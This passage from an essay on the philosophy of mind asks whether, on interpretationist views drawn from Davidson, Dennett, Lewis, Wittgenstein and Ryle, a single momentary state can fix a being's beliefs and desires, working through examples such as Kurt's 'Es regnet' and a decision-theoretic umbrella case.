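# Interpretationism and time: can a mind be identified from a single momentary state?

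## What interpretationism says, and three claims about time

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Its supporters look at how a person, animal or machine behaves in its surroundings, and ask which beliefs and desires would make sense of that behavior as a whole.

A photograph shows a woman with one arm in the air. She may be waving to a friend, voting for a motion, stretching or reaching for a shelf. Each possibility involves different beliefs and wants, and the picture fits them all. A few seconds of film would probably show which it was. The film may only supply evidence about a state of mind she was already in when the photograph was taken. Or being in that state of mind may partly consist in what she did before and does afterwards, in which case even a perfect record of the single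 moment would leave out part of what puts her in that state. The difference hardly matters for a woman with an ordinary life before and after the photograph, but it matters a good deal for data-scant systems, which offer an interpreter very little behaviour because they are short-lived, silent or paralysed, or because hardly anyone watches them.

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim about the world. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of wanting Australia to win the Ashes, a cricket series. People can take different attitudes to the claim that Australia wins the Ashes. One fan hopes for it, another fears it, and a third believes it will happen but doesn't care. Similarly, the woman who is voting wants the motion to pass and believes that raising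 her arm will help, while the woman who is stretching may have no opinion about any motion.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson summed up interpretationism in one sentence of his essay *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*. He wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. Byrne notes in *Interpretivism* that the sentence would be empty if "fully informed" already covered the speaker's meanings and beliefs. Cameron (2013) points out in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* that Davidson's interpreter also can't look inside the speaker's head. The interpreter works from what people say and do, and where they say and do it. An ideal interpreter has all the permitted evidence, makes no mistakes with it, and so discovers every belief the speaker has.

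In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defines a believer as any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" by what he calls the intentional strategy. Someone using this strategy treats the system as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. They then predict that it will pursue those desires in the light of those beliefs.

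That may sound too generous, and Dennett raises the worry himself with the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The strategy has to yield predictions that people did not already have. He is willing to grant a thermostat, unlike the lectern, half a dozen very thin beliefs, as the lowest case on a scale that runs up to human beings.

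He also used the word "interpretationism" for the looser idea that whether a person has a belief is like whether a person has style or talent, so that the answer depends on one's interests. He distanced himself from this relativism, arguing that anyone may choose whether to try the strategy, but whether it works on a given system is an objective fact. Cameron uses the word without the relativism, to mean that a being has a thought if and only if it is interpretable as having that thought, and that all thinkers are in some sense rational. She also distinguishes the view from the older behaviourism, whose defenders tried to translate talk of wanting an ice cream into talk of behaviour. Interpretationists need no such translation. Countless patterns of behaviour could lead an interpreter to attribute the same desire for ice cream, each alongside a different set of other thoughts.

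William Child, whose terms Cameron takes up, calls interpretationism "pure" when interpretability is enough for having attitudes. Some philosophers would supplement it with a further condition, such as the right kind of inner workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) mentions one motive for doing so: some pure versions might attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers. A philosopher could also require the right kind of past. That would rule out creatures without one, but only because of the added requirement, which would need its own defence.

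David Lewis's work is relevant here, although Byrne says firmly that Lewis did not hold the view. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we have all the physical facts about a man named Karl and must solve for his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis says he is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out, and he uses an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question. The puzzle about the photograph takes the same two forms. One can ask how long somebody has to watch the woman to find out that she wants the motion to pass, or how long a stretch of physical fact it takes to make it true that she does.

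The permitted evidence differs as well. As Chalmers describes the contrast, Davidson restricts his interpreter to behaviour, whereas Lewis draws on every physical fact, the state of Karl's brain included. A single moment therefore contains far more for Lewis than it does for Davidson. (One of the things Lewis wants explained, as it happens, is Karl's arm going up. Whatever beliefs and desires we give Karl should make it a good thing, by his lights, for his arm to go up then.)

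### Charity, holism and underdetermination

If the woman raises her arm at a kerb as a taxi approaches, nearly everyone will take her to believe that a taxi is coming and to want it to stop. Nobody will think she believes that the taxi is a rain cloud and that raised arms drive rain clouds away, although this would explain her action just as well. Interpreters pass over such readings because they follow a rule of charity, by which an interpretation should make its subject largely rational and largely right about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the rule into coherence among a person's beliefs and correspondence between those beliefs and their causes.

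Davidson needed the rule because the sentences a stranger holds true depend both on what the sentences mean and on what the stranger believes, and the interpreter knows neither. She starts by assuming that he believes what she would believe in his place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that this assumption is a requirement rather than a kindness, because where an interpreter cannot find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret. Lewis softened the rule to also allow Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Dennett's version attributes to a system the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. Both versions require the interpreter to consider what the subject has seen and learned, which a photograph leaves out.

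Holism is the thesis that nobody can attribute one attitude without attributing many others. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thinks it would take a bit of a story to make us accept that the man really believed rabbits were birds. We would want to know what he thought about fur and feathers, or whether he had misunderstood the bet. Even a plainly false belief requires related true ones. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by and that he seems to see a snake on it. For the same reason, Davidson tested an interpretation against the whole of a person's behaviour rather than any single item of it.

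Drawing a conclusion about time from holism requires a further argument. According to holism, a believer has many attitudes, but she might have all of them at once. Showing them all obviously takes time, since she can do only so much in a moment.

Several conflicting interpretations may also fit all the evidence that an interpreter is allowed to use. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and the standard example comes from W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She writes down "Lo, a rabbit", but one observation can't settle the meaning, so she keeps asking. The speaker assents at a second rabbit of a different colour and dissents at an owl, which rules out a colour word and a general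 word for animals. "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" still fits, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one, such as an ear, and no amount of pointing will distinguish the two.

So more evidence rules out more rival interpretations, but it doesn't always leave only one. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a text in cipher is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings both fit. Three letters of cipher could stand for "cat", "dog" or "the", but a full page can rarely be read in two ways. The photograph is closer to the three letters, because it leaves several interpretations open.

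Philosophers disagree about rival interpretations that meet every constraint. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Davidson compared the rivals to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same pattern of temperatures. Lewis would not accept that two quite different accounts of Karl's beliefs could both fit perfectly. He wrote that a proof that they could would only show that we had missed one of the constraints. The disagreement is over whether the problem lies in what anyone can find out or in what there is to find out, and arguments about time tend to blur this distinction.

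### Three claims about time

Three claims are easy to run together:

1. A real interpreter, with limited evidence, time and skill, cannot tell from a snapshot what a system believes.
2. The complete momentary state of a system does not settle what it believes.
3. Nothing that existed for only an instant could believe anything.

The photograph supports the list's claim about real interpreters and snapshots, and so does the Somerset Maugham tale that opens Dennett's essay. A servant in the market at Baghdad sees Death make what looks like a threatening gesture and flees to Samarra. The gesture was only a start of surprise, because Death had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. The servant saw the whole gesture from very close up and still misread it.

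Brief evidence can still be enough. In another of Dennett's examples, an observer overhears one side of a telephone call in which a Mrs Gardner learns that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner and asks for a bottle of wine. The observer predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Half a minute of talk is enough because the observer already knows so much about husbands, bosses and dinners. Similarly, a caption reading "branch meeting, show of hands" would settle most of what the photograph leaves open, but a real interpreter can't work from the snapshot alone, with nothing before or after it.

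A snapshot is what an observer can pick up from a system at one moment. The complete momentary state is every physical fact about the system at one instant, whether or not anybody observes it. In the woman's case, it includes the position of every molecule and the condition of every nerve cell, as well as the position of her arm. A third notion adds the system's dispositions to that state, meaning its readiness to behave in certain ways if certain conditions arise. For example, a wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if a furnace later melts it before anyone drops it.

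Lewis keeps these apart in his inventory of the physical facts about Karl, which includes Karl's present state, his physical history, and the laws and "if this, then that" dependences that connect particular facts. A complete state and the laws of nature may well together fix every disposition, in which case mentioning dispositions adds nothing. It is still useful to name them separately because interpretationists rely on them so heavily. Cameron, for example, counts a subject as interpretable if there would be enough evidence of the thought in at least one suitable situation that never comes about. This is how she deals with dreamers, deceivers and people who cannot move.

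Sleep shows why the three claims need to be distinguished. Suppose a sleeping man believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers uses this belief to illustrate dispositional attitudes, which a person has even while they are inactive, as opposed to occurrent ones, which are active at the time. (In an artificial neural network, he suggests, dispositional attitudes would sit in the weights, the fixed strengths of its connections, and occurrent ones in the passing activity.) A real interpreter could not learn the man's belief from a photograph of him asleep. Suppose, however, that the belief depends only on the present condition of his brain, which would lead him to answer "Paris" if somebody woke him and asked. Then his complete momentary state, dispositions included, settles what he believes, even though the photograph doesn't reveal it. Now suppose that an exact copy of the man appeared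 and vanished within a single instant. If the belief depends only on the momentary state, the copy had it too, though it never woke or answered anyone.

Because the story is consistent, it shows that the failure of snapshots proves neither of the other claims. It is not evidence that beliefs really work this way. A critic may well reply that the copy never had any dealings with Paris and so had no beliefs about it. This reply rejects the supposition that only the present brain state counts, so the critic needs a reason that doesn't depend on how little a snapshot shows.

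The other two claims are logically linked, but only in one direction. If a thing that exists for only an instant could not have beliefs, and an instant-long copy of a believer is possible, then the complete momentary state doesn't settle belief, because the original and the copy share that state but differ in what they believe. The reverse does not follow, because a momentary state might leave some of a creature's beliefs unsettled and still be enough for it to have others.

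Dennett illustrates this with Twin Earth, a near-perfect replica of our planet that the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined. You and your replica there both believe that the boiler is on. Your belief is about the boiler in your cellar, and your replica's is about a boiler on Twin Earth, even if nothing inside the two of you differs in any way that bears on boilers. So what is inside you does not completely determine what you believe, although you both believe something.

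That case is missing a place, but not necessarily a past or a future. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, made a related concession when he called his original question "unduly individualistic", since it would have been the right one only if Karl were the sole being of his kind. Anyone asking whether time matters should therefore include the surroundings, and ask whether the state of the woman, the room and everyone in it at one instant would still leave her beliefs open. For a thermostat the answer looks easy, because its boiler is the one it is attached to now. But which boiler a person has in mind may depend on which one she has seen, which is a fact about her past.

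## Conceptual arguments that one moment is not enough

Which boiler a person has in mind is one detail of one belief. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked about a whole attitude. He wondered whether someone could "have a feeling of ardent love or hope for one second," whatever came before or after it. He didn't answer the question, but the surrounding remarks suggest that he expected the answer to be no.

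Wittgenstein imagines a critic who complains that he talks as if nobody really hoped for anything now. He accepts that people hope now, but says that what happens now gets its importance from its surroundings. The curve of a slice of melon is not a smile, even if a smiling mouth has the same curve, because, as he puts it, a smiling mouth smiles only in a human face.

Wittgenstein's next example is a man who sits in his room hoping that a friend will come and bring him some money. If we cut one minute out of this scene and put it in different surroundings, the words the man mutters no longer belong to the same language, and money may not exist. Wittgenstein then does the same to a coronation. In our world, the minute in which the crown touches the king's head is a picture of pomp. In a world where gold is the cheapest metal and such a robe costs very little to make, the crown looks like a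 parody of a respectable hat, even though nothing within the minute has changed.

These examples involve both social and temporal surroundings. The price of gold is a fact about the society around the king, most of which exists at the same time as he does. So the coronation mainly shows, as Twin Earth does, that what is going on in one place can depend on what is true elsewhere. It bears on time only indirectly, because nothing is money or a crown unless people have treated it as such for a while. The question about one second is directly about time, but Wittgenstein relies on his readers' sense of what they would say to answer it.

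He relies on it again in Part II of *Philosophical Investigations*, where he notes that "For a second he felt violent pain" is an ordinary sentence, but it sounds odd to say that a man felt deep grief for a second. He asks whether it sounds odd only because it hardly ever happens, and suggests that "grief" describes a pattern that recurs, with variations, in the course of a life. If a man's signs of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, we would not find the pattern of sorrow or the pattern of joy in him.

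A person can have an attitude at a given moment even if that moment alone does not make it true that she has it. A grieving person will protest that she feels grief now. Wittgenstein compares this with asking someone "But aren't you playing chess now?" The answer may well be yes. A player waiting for her opponent to move is playing chess at that moment, but only because of the moves before and after it and the rules that govern them. Similarly, a woman is a widow at every moment after her husband's death because of that earlier event.

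Wittgenstein's case is stronger for love, hope and grief than for belief. He says that when he sat down on a chair, he of course believed it would bear him, but the thought of its collapsing never crossed his mind. He also asks what it is to believe Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He looks at what the belief leads someone to do, such as search for a proof, and at what that searching consists in, rather than at any feeling of certainty. Although searching takes time, someone might be ready to search at a single moment.

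Intention is closer to the example of the photograph of the woman with her arm in the air. In a heated discussion, a man opens his mouth, draws a breath, holds it and lets it out again. Anyone watching can tell that he wanted to object but decided not to. In a doctor's surgery, the same breath would mean only that he had done what the doctor asked.

### What a stopwatch can time

Wittgenstein asked many such questions, and Mole (2018) examines what they could prove in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*. Several come from *Zettel*, a collection of remarks published after Wittgenstein's death. In one, he describes a game in which people time an impression with a stopwatch, and says that they couldn't time knowledge, ability or understanding in this way. Someone can press the button when a noise starts, but it is hard to say when they should press it for an understanding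 of French.

Mole shows that understanding does have a duration. In his examples, Smith understands how one-day cricket is scored from when she studies the rules until somebody changes them, and she knows Jones's telephone number until hearing the lottery numbers makes her forget it. Both periods have a rough beginning and end. So a lack of duration can't be why a stopwatch fails to time understanding. Mole finds six other possible reasons, which have very different implications for whether a single moment is enough to identify a mind.

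The simplest argument, that the word "understand" is vague, does not show that one moment is not enough. The word "impression" is also vague, and people can time impressions.

The winning goal in a football match is a better comparison. Nobody can identify it as the winner when it goes in, because that depends on the rest of the match. If beliefs depended on later events in this way, a believer's complete momentary state would not determine what she believes.

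Mole also borrows the distinction in metaphysics between enduring and perduring. Something endures if everything essential to it is present at each moment it exists. It perdures if it essentially has parts spread over time, such as a beginning, a middle and an end. On Mole's reading of Wittgenstein, pains endure and emotions perdure. People put love to the test but not pain, and nobody says that a pain wasn't true pain because it passed so quickly. An attitude that perdures could not belong to something that existed for only an instant. But Mole doubts that the distinction neatly separates emotions from sensations. A burst of joy on a sunny day may simply last for a while, whereas enjoyment of a triumph may have to develop in a certain order.

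Understanding could instead be a disposition. Wittgenstein says that a spot check can establish whether a state of consciousness is still there, but not whether a disposition is. He also remarks that people hardly ever say they have believed something "uninterruptedly" since yesterday. An interruption would be a period of unbelief, and sleep is not one. A man who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep, even though he would fail every spot check.

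Mole thinks Wittgenstein had another account in mind for hope and expectation, on which hoping is a way of doing other things. A man who expects a visitor looks at his calendar, turns down another invitation and wonders whether the visitor smokes. He may be whistling because he hopes the visitor will come, even if he isn't thinking of the visitor while he whistles. None of these activities is essential, but he has to be doing something. Mole suggests that sometimes a person's hope may consist only in saying "I hope you'll come", and so last only as long as it takes to say it. That would be a hope of about one second, which seems hard to reconcile with the remark about ardent hope, although the speaker would still need a language and somebody to invite.

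This account also has trouble explaining what a hope is about. If a man paces up and down expectantly, the account must explain why he is expecting one visitor and not another. The name he utters can't settle this, because people sometimes say one name and mean another. Mole recalls the Reverend Spooner, who ended a sermon by explaining that he had meant "Saint Paul" wherever he had said "Aristotle".

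In Mole's last explanation, a chess player says "I'm moving my bishop" and is asked "How long are you moving it?" Her hand movement can be timed, but the rules of chess describe only where the bishop was and where it is now. Mole thinks the processes by which people think and understand may relate to their thoughts as the moving hand relates to the game. If so, the awkward question shows only that someone has used the language of the game to ask about the hand.

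We cannot time a belief with a stopwatch, but this is weak evidence that having a belief takes more than a moment. It would matter a great deal if beliefs depended on what happens at other times, as winning goals and love do, but other explanations fit our inability to time them just as well.

### Belief as a disposition

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known account of belief as a disposition in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that philosophers had mistaken words such as "know" and "believe" for the names of hidden events. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures, but being a solicitor is not a further, hidden activity.

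In Ryle's example, a skater believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He skates warily, warns other people, shudders and pictures disasters. He agrees when others say that the ice is thin, and he draws conclusions from it. To believe it is to be prone to do all of this. Ryle calls a statement about a disposition an "inference-ticket" because it entitles whoever holds it to predict and explain what the skater does. Similarly, we can say that a sleeping man knows French, meaning roughly that he would cope if someone addressed him in French when he was awake, sober and not in a panic.

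Ryle's view would explain why real interpreters do badly with snapshots. A disposition that can show itself in a dozen ways will show itself in only one or two at any moment, and often in none. A photograph of the skater close to the bank fits a belief that the ice is thin, but it also fits his being a beginner or waiting for a friend.

A thing that existed for only an instant might still have beliefs. Ryle says that a lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve in any water we put it in. A lump that existed for an instant would have no time to dissolve, but it could still be true that it would have dissolved. If beliefs are like solubility, a thing could have them without existing long enough to act on them.

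Ryle has another example that points the other way. A man who has never smoked is not a smoker, however readily he would take to it, and Ryle says that the habit could not exist without episodes of smoking. If beliefs were like habits, a believer would need a record. Ryle does compare the two, because people slip into beliefs and give them up. But imagine that the skater hears the ice crack. He believes at once that it is thin, before he has slowed down or warned anybody, and he would have believed it even if a helicopter had plucked him off the ice a moment later. In this respect his belief is closer to the solubility of sugar than to smoking. (He does have a past in which he learned about ice, and the example doesn't show that he could do without it.)

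Ryle would not have said that the skater's momentary state contains the belief, because he thought statements about dispositions don't report any state of affairs, open or hidden. Even so, the skater's present state may be all that entitles us to expect wary skating.

Mole finds a puzzle in *Zettel* that makes it hard to say whether a person has even a disposition at a given moment. A man needs a minute and a half to do a calculation, and at noon his pulse will fall too low for him to do it. The puzzle is whether he can do it at 11:59. If he had started at 11:58, he would now be in the middle of it and would finish in time, but if he hasn't started, it is already too late. We are inclined to say both that he has the ability and that he has lost it. Mole's solution is to distinguish what a person could now have been doing from what he could now do.

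An exact copy of a believer that vanished within an instant would raise the same difficulty. It would have no time to do anything, but if it had lasted, it would have done just what the original does. Whether it has the original's dispositions depends on whether we count what it could do in that instant or what it would have done had it lasted. We usually count the second. For example, we call a glass fragile even when a furnace is about to melt it.

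### Kurt in the rain

Ryle describes what a believer is prone to do, while Davidson asks how an interpreter could work out from scratch what someone believes. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), published a year before Lewis's essay of the same name, he considers a man, Kurt, who says "Es regnet". German speakers know that Kurt has said that it is raining. Davidson asks what evidence would support this interpretation for someone who knows no German and nothing about Kurt's beliefs.

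Suppose that Kurt speaks at noon on Saturday, in the rain, on a wet street. He may have said that it is raining, that it is noon or that the street is wet. He may have been lying, in which case the words could mean that the sun is shining. Or he may have made a mistake, so that they mean "it is snowing" and he took the rain for snow. One utterance fits all five readings. An interpreter who stayed for a few more days and sometimes tried the sentence out on Kurt could keep a diary like this:

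| Occasion | Kurt's response to "Es regnet" | Reading in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday noon, rain, wet street | Says it | None |
| Saturday, five o'clock, still raining | Agrees | It is noon |
| Monday, sunshine, street cleaners have hosed the road | Disagrees | The street is wet |
| Tuesday, rain, Kurt alone at his window | Mutters it and fetches an umbrella | He is lying |
| Wednesday, snow | Disagrees and says "Es schneit" | He takes rain for snow |

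The last two rows serve a different purpose from the ones above them. If Kurt lies, he utters a sentence he doesn't hold true, whereas if he makes a mistake, he holds a false sentence true. Davidson starts from the attitude of holding a sentence true because an interpreter can recognise this attitude without knowing what the sentence means. Kirk Ludwig explains in *Donald Davidson* (2011) that Davidson simply assumes that more basic behaviour would reveal it.

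The interpreter begins by observing that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and that it is raining near him then. From many such observations, she generalises that Kurt holds the sentence true at a given time if and only if it is raining near him then. She then applies charity by assuming that Kurt is mostly right about the weather. If he is, the sentence is true under the same conditions in which he holds it true, so "Es regnet" means that it is raining. She does the same for other sentences, works out what the individual words contribute, and uses the result to predict what Kurt will say next.

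The principle of charity helps little with a single utterance. The interpreter is supposed to interpret Kurt so that he is largely right, but a single utterance can only be right or wrong. If she assumes he was right on Saturday, she can rule out a lie or a mistake, but she still can't tell whether he meant the rain, the hour or the wet street, since he would be right about any of them. She also needs a pattern of utterances before she can judge that he is wrong. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" on a dry Friday while an upstairs neighbour is watering her window boxes. If this were the first entry in the diary, the sentence might seem to be about dripping. After a month of entries made in rain and sunshine, it looks like a mistake. Ludwig describes this later correction as part of the method, in which the interpreter treats some beliefs as false after all if that makes better sense of the speaker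 as a whole.

Holism requires the interpreter to consider more than a single sentence or action. "Es regnet" shares words with "Es regnet nicht", and the interpreter can learn what "nicht" means only by comparing several such pairs of sentences. To infer from the umbrella that Kurt believes it is raining, the interpreter must assume that he also wants to stay dry. Other pairs of belief and desire could also explain the umbrella, and formal models of choice represent such rival pairs numerically.

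Some rival interpretations fit every observation the interpreter records, as "undetached rabbit part" did for Quine's translator. Ludwig adds that any cause has its effect only given certain background conditions, so an interpreter could systematically treat those conditions as the causes instead and end up with a very different theory of Kurt's language. More days of observing Kurt in the street would not help her rule out these alternatives.

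According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson says in his more careful statements that the target of interpretation is one person's speech over a given period. A real interpreter certainly needs such a period.

### The argument in numbered steps

The stronger claims about time need an argument that goes beyond Kurt's interpreter and her diary. It might run as follows:

1. Someone has a belief, desire or intention if and only if a correct interpretation attributes it to them.
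2. A correct interpretation has to satisfy charity and holism.
3. An interpretation can satisfy charity and holism only by fitting a pattern across many occasions.
4. A single moment contains no pattern across many occasions.
5. Therefore, a single moment is never enough to make it true that someone has a belief, desire or intention.

If the argument worked, it would also show that a thing that existed for only an instant could not have attitudes.

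The first premise is interpretationism, so the argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that beliefs are inner states which behaviour merely reveals. The premise also doesn't specify whether the interpreter may examine Kurt's brain, as Lewis's interpreter can.

Ludwig explains why the second premise, which most interpretationists will grant, is less secure than it looks. Davidson holds that being largely right about one's surroundings is part of what it is to be a speaker, because no interpreter could succeed without assuming it. His argument therefore depends on his confidence that the interpreter does succeed.

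The problem begins with the third premise. Holism requires Kurt to have many attitudes, but he may have them all at once. Charity can also be satisfied at a single moment. At noon on Saturday, Kurt believes that it is raining, that he is standing on a street, that water is wet and thousands of other things, and an interpretation can make most of these beliefs true without reference to any other day. Finding out what he believes takes many occasions, but that is different from having the beliefs. Similarly, a gambler may need hundreds of throws to discover that a die is loaded, even though the lead is inside it the whole time.

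Davidson replies with an argument he took from Quine. People learn a language from what others do and say in public, so there can't be more to meaning than public evidence could reveal. We could find the lead in the die by sawing it in half, but there is no comparable further fact about what Kurt means that an interpreter with all the evidence could still miss. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the evidence stretches over time but the belief does not.

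Ludwig doubts that the evidence goes that far. If conflicting interpretations remain once all the evidence is in, the natural conclusion is that it leaves something out. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis sees a "persistent bias" in the way Davidson draws his views about the mind from considerations of language and interpretation. Identifying a bias doesn't refute those views, but the die example shows how such reasoning could go wrong. Facts about how someone finds a thing out support conclusions about the thing itself only with a further premise, and Ludwig questions the premise needed here.

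Even if Davidson's reply stands, it doesn't show that one moment is not enough. According to Ludwig, the interpreter's evidence ultimately consists of the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour, and her theory has to be right about what he would say as well as what he does say. We can then read the whole diary as a list of things that are true of Kurt at noon on Saturday. He would agree if someone asked him in the rain at five o'clock, disagree if the rain stopped and the street stayed wet, and say "Es schneit" if it snowed. He may have all these dispositions at once, even if he doesn't survive until Monday.

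Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on what counts as an occasion. If only actual occasions count, it is almost trivially true. Kurt takes most of a second to say "Es regnet", so at any one instant he isn't saying anything. But the third premise is then unsupported, because the interpretation could fit what Kurt would do just as well as what he has done. If possible occasions also count, the third premise becomes plausible, but the fourth is false. So the argument works only if "occasion" includes possible occasions in the third premise but not in the fourth.

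An interpretationist could repair the argument by claiming that the past helps determine what a person means in a way that dispositions can't. Davidson thought that what people mean by their words generally reflects what causes them to use those words. Suppose that Kurt's word is about rain because he learned to use it in response to rain. Then no description of Kurt at noon, however complete, will include everything that makes his belief a belief about rain. This claim is about causes, so it doesn't depend on the number of entries in the diary, and it needs its own defence. Philosophers usually test such a defence on Swampman, an imaginary being who is a replica of a man but has no past.

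### Pains, sudden thoughts and self-knowledge

Other critics dispute the conclusion itself, because some mental states, usually pain in their examples, seem complete in a moment. Wittgenstein would agree about pain, which he contrasted with grief. But a counterexample has to be a propositional attitude, and pain is not directed at any claim about the world.

Even pain may not be a clear case of something complete in a moment. Steward's *Occurrent States* (2018) discusses Brian O'Shaughnessy's view that no experience is a state. He holds that even the experience of staring at a motionless scene constantly renews itself, whereas the viewer's knowledge that nine and five make fourteen simply continues. Steward agrees that experience and process are closely related. She also reports Matthew Soteriou's example of a person watching an object that suddenly vanishes. The person doesn't see the object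 both there and gone at any instant, so it seems that he can see it vanish only over an interval. On this picture, experience needs a stretch of time, while knowledge can be fully present at each instant, which nearly reverses Wittgenstein's contrast between pain and hope.

A better objection is that some thoughts seem to arrive all at once, as when someone on a train thinks "I've left the oven on". *Philosophical Investigations* contains a similar case, in which a man exclaims "Now I have it!" and can then set out a whole scheme in detail. Wittgenstein says that the man's knowledge began when the idea struck him. But more than a flash or a picture began then, because the man could now do something he couldn't do before. The passenger's thought, too, is about an oven only if she can connect it with dinner, gas bills and fires. This is a good reason to deny that the flash was the whole thought,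 but not to look for the rest of it at other times, since she may have all these abilities while the thought strikes her.

People also know what they are thinking without watching themselves over time. Ryle observes that someone who has been paying attention to what he is doing can say what it was without looking for evidence or making an inference. If Kurt's thought that it is raining consisted in a pattern over several days, it would be strange that he could report it so easily.

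Part of the answer is that people don't need to inspect everything that makes a report true. The chess player knows she is playing chess without going back over her moves. Some reports may not rest on inspection at all. Mole compares "I hope you'll come" to a promise, which creates the commitment it mentions. A person who makes a promise doesn't have to observe himself to find out that he has made it. The comparison works better for hopes and intentions than for beliefs, as nobody can make himself believe that it is raining by saying so. It also fails for some states in between, such as love. Wittgenstein allows that a man may ask whether he really loves a woman or is only fooling himself, and that he would answer by calling up memories and imagining how he would feel in various situations.

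The objection has more force against a dependence on the future. Mole mentions the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who supposed that anyone who knows something must be able to know that they know it. This can't hold at every moment if later events help determine whether a person knew. Perhaps we can accept that for knowledge, but it is harder to accept that Kurt, under his umbrella, can't yet tell whether he thinks it is raining because that depends partly on what he does on Monday. A dependence on the past is easier to accept, because the past is already in place whether or not he thinks about it, just as a woman can know she is a widow without thinking back to the funeral.

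## Formal models of interpretation and choice

When Kurt fetched his umbrella, he might have believed that the sky was clear and enjoyed carrying umbrellas. Formal models assign numbers to the beliefs and desires in such rival pairs. We can then work out which pairs would explain an action, and what else the person would have to do for us to tell the pairs apart.

Lewis outlined a model of this kind in his 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs it with the help of Lewis's letters. Elliott thinks readers have relied too heavily on the earlier essay about Karl, which Lewis came to regard as "too behaviouristic".

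The model rests on what Lewis called principles of fit, which link mental states to their usual causes and effects. For example, if round things in front of the eyes typically cause a state, that state may be the experience of seeing something round, provided it also typically leads to the belief that something round is there. Beliefs and desires that make raising one's hand a good idea should typically produce an intention to raise it, and a state is that intention only if it typically makes the hand go up. A photograph of a raised arm shows only the last step in such a sequence.

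In the simplified version, two functions describe a person. The function P gives a probability to every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be. The function U gives every world a number for how good it would be in the person's eyes. When she learns some piece of evidence, e, she drops the worlds in which e is false and keeps the rest in the same proportions as before. Philosophers call this conditionalisation, and they write the resulting probabilities as P(·|e). The value of an action b is then an average over the worlds in which she does it, with the likelier worlds counting for more:

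V(b) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | e and b) × U(w)

P and U fit a person if, whatever evidence she received, she would then do something with at least as high a value as any alternative.

The definition covers evidence that the agent never receives. In Elliott's example, a man who fears clowns is disposed to run away from red noses and silly shoes. If the circus never comes to town, he never runs, and an interpreter who considered only what he did would miss the fear.

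Lewis called this picture oversimplified. He doubted that any real person could store so much information, and the model does not allow for changes in someone's basic values. He also did not think that people are perfectly rational. Elliott explains that, for Lewis, our everyday understanding of one another treats people as roughly rational, so an interpretation is worse if it makes Karl wiser than people generally are.

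### Three people and an umbrella

Suppose that staying dry is worth 10 to someone, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella all day subtracts 2. The umbrella always works, so taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is p, leaving it at home is worth 10 × (1 − p). Taking it is therefore better whenever p is above 20%.

Ann has these values and thinks rain is 80% likely, but she would lower this to 5% if she heard a sunny forecast. Ben thinks rain is only 10% likely, but he enjoys carrying an umbrella, so carrying one is a gain of 1 for him rather than a loss of 2. Cara shares Ann's values and her 80% estimate, but she ignores forecasts. All three take their umbrellas, and we could not tell them apart from a photograph of them on their doorsteps.

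The table shows what each of them would do in three situations. The numbers in brackets are the values of taking the umbrella and of leaving it, assuming Ben trusts forecasts as much as Ann does.

| Situation | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Takes it (8, 2) | Takes it (11, 9) | Takes it (8, 2) |
| Sunny forecast | Leaves it (8, 9.5) | Takes it (11, just under 10) | Takes it (8, 2) |
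| A raincoat that keeps them dry anyway | Leaves it (8, 10) | Takes it (11, 10) | Leaves it (8, 10) |

The forecast distinguishes Ann from Ben and Cara, who still look alike until somebody gives them raincoats. Cara then no longer needs an umbrella, but Ben still takes his because he enjoys carrying it.

The model doesn't imply that Cara is irrational, because she and Ann each respond correctly by the standard of their own P. For Ann's estimate to fall from 80% to 5%, she must think a sunny forecast 76 times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Cara must think it equally likely before either, perhaps because she believes that forecasters guess. So their P functions already differ on the doorstep, although they agree about the chance of rain. An observer has to wait for a forecast to discover the difference.

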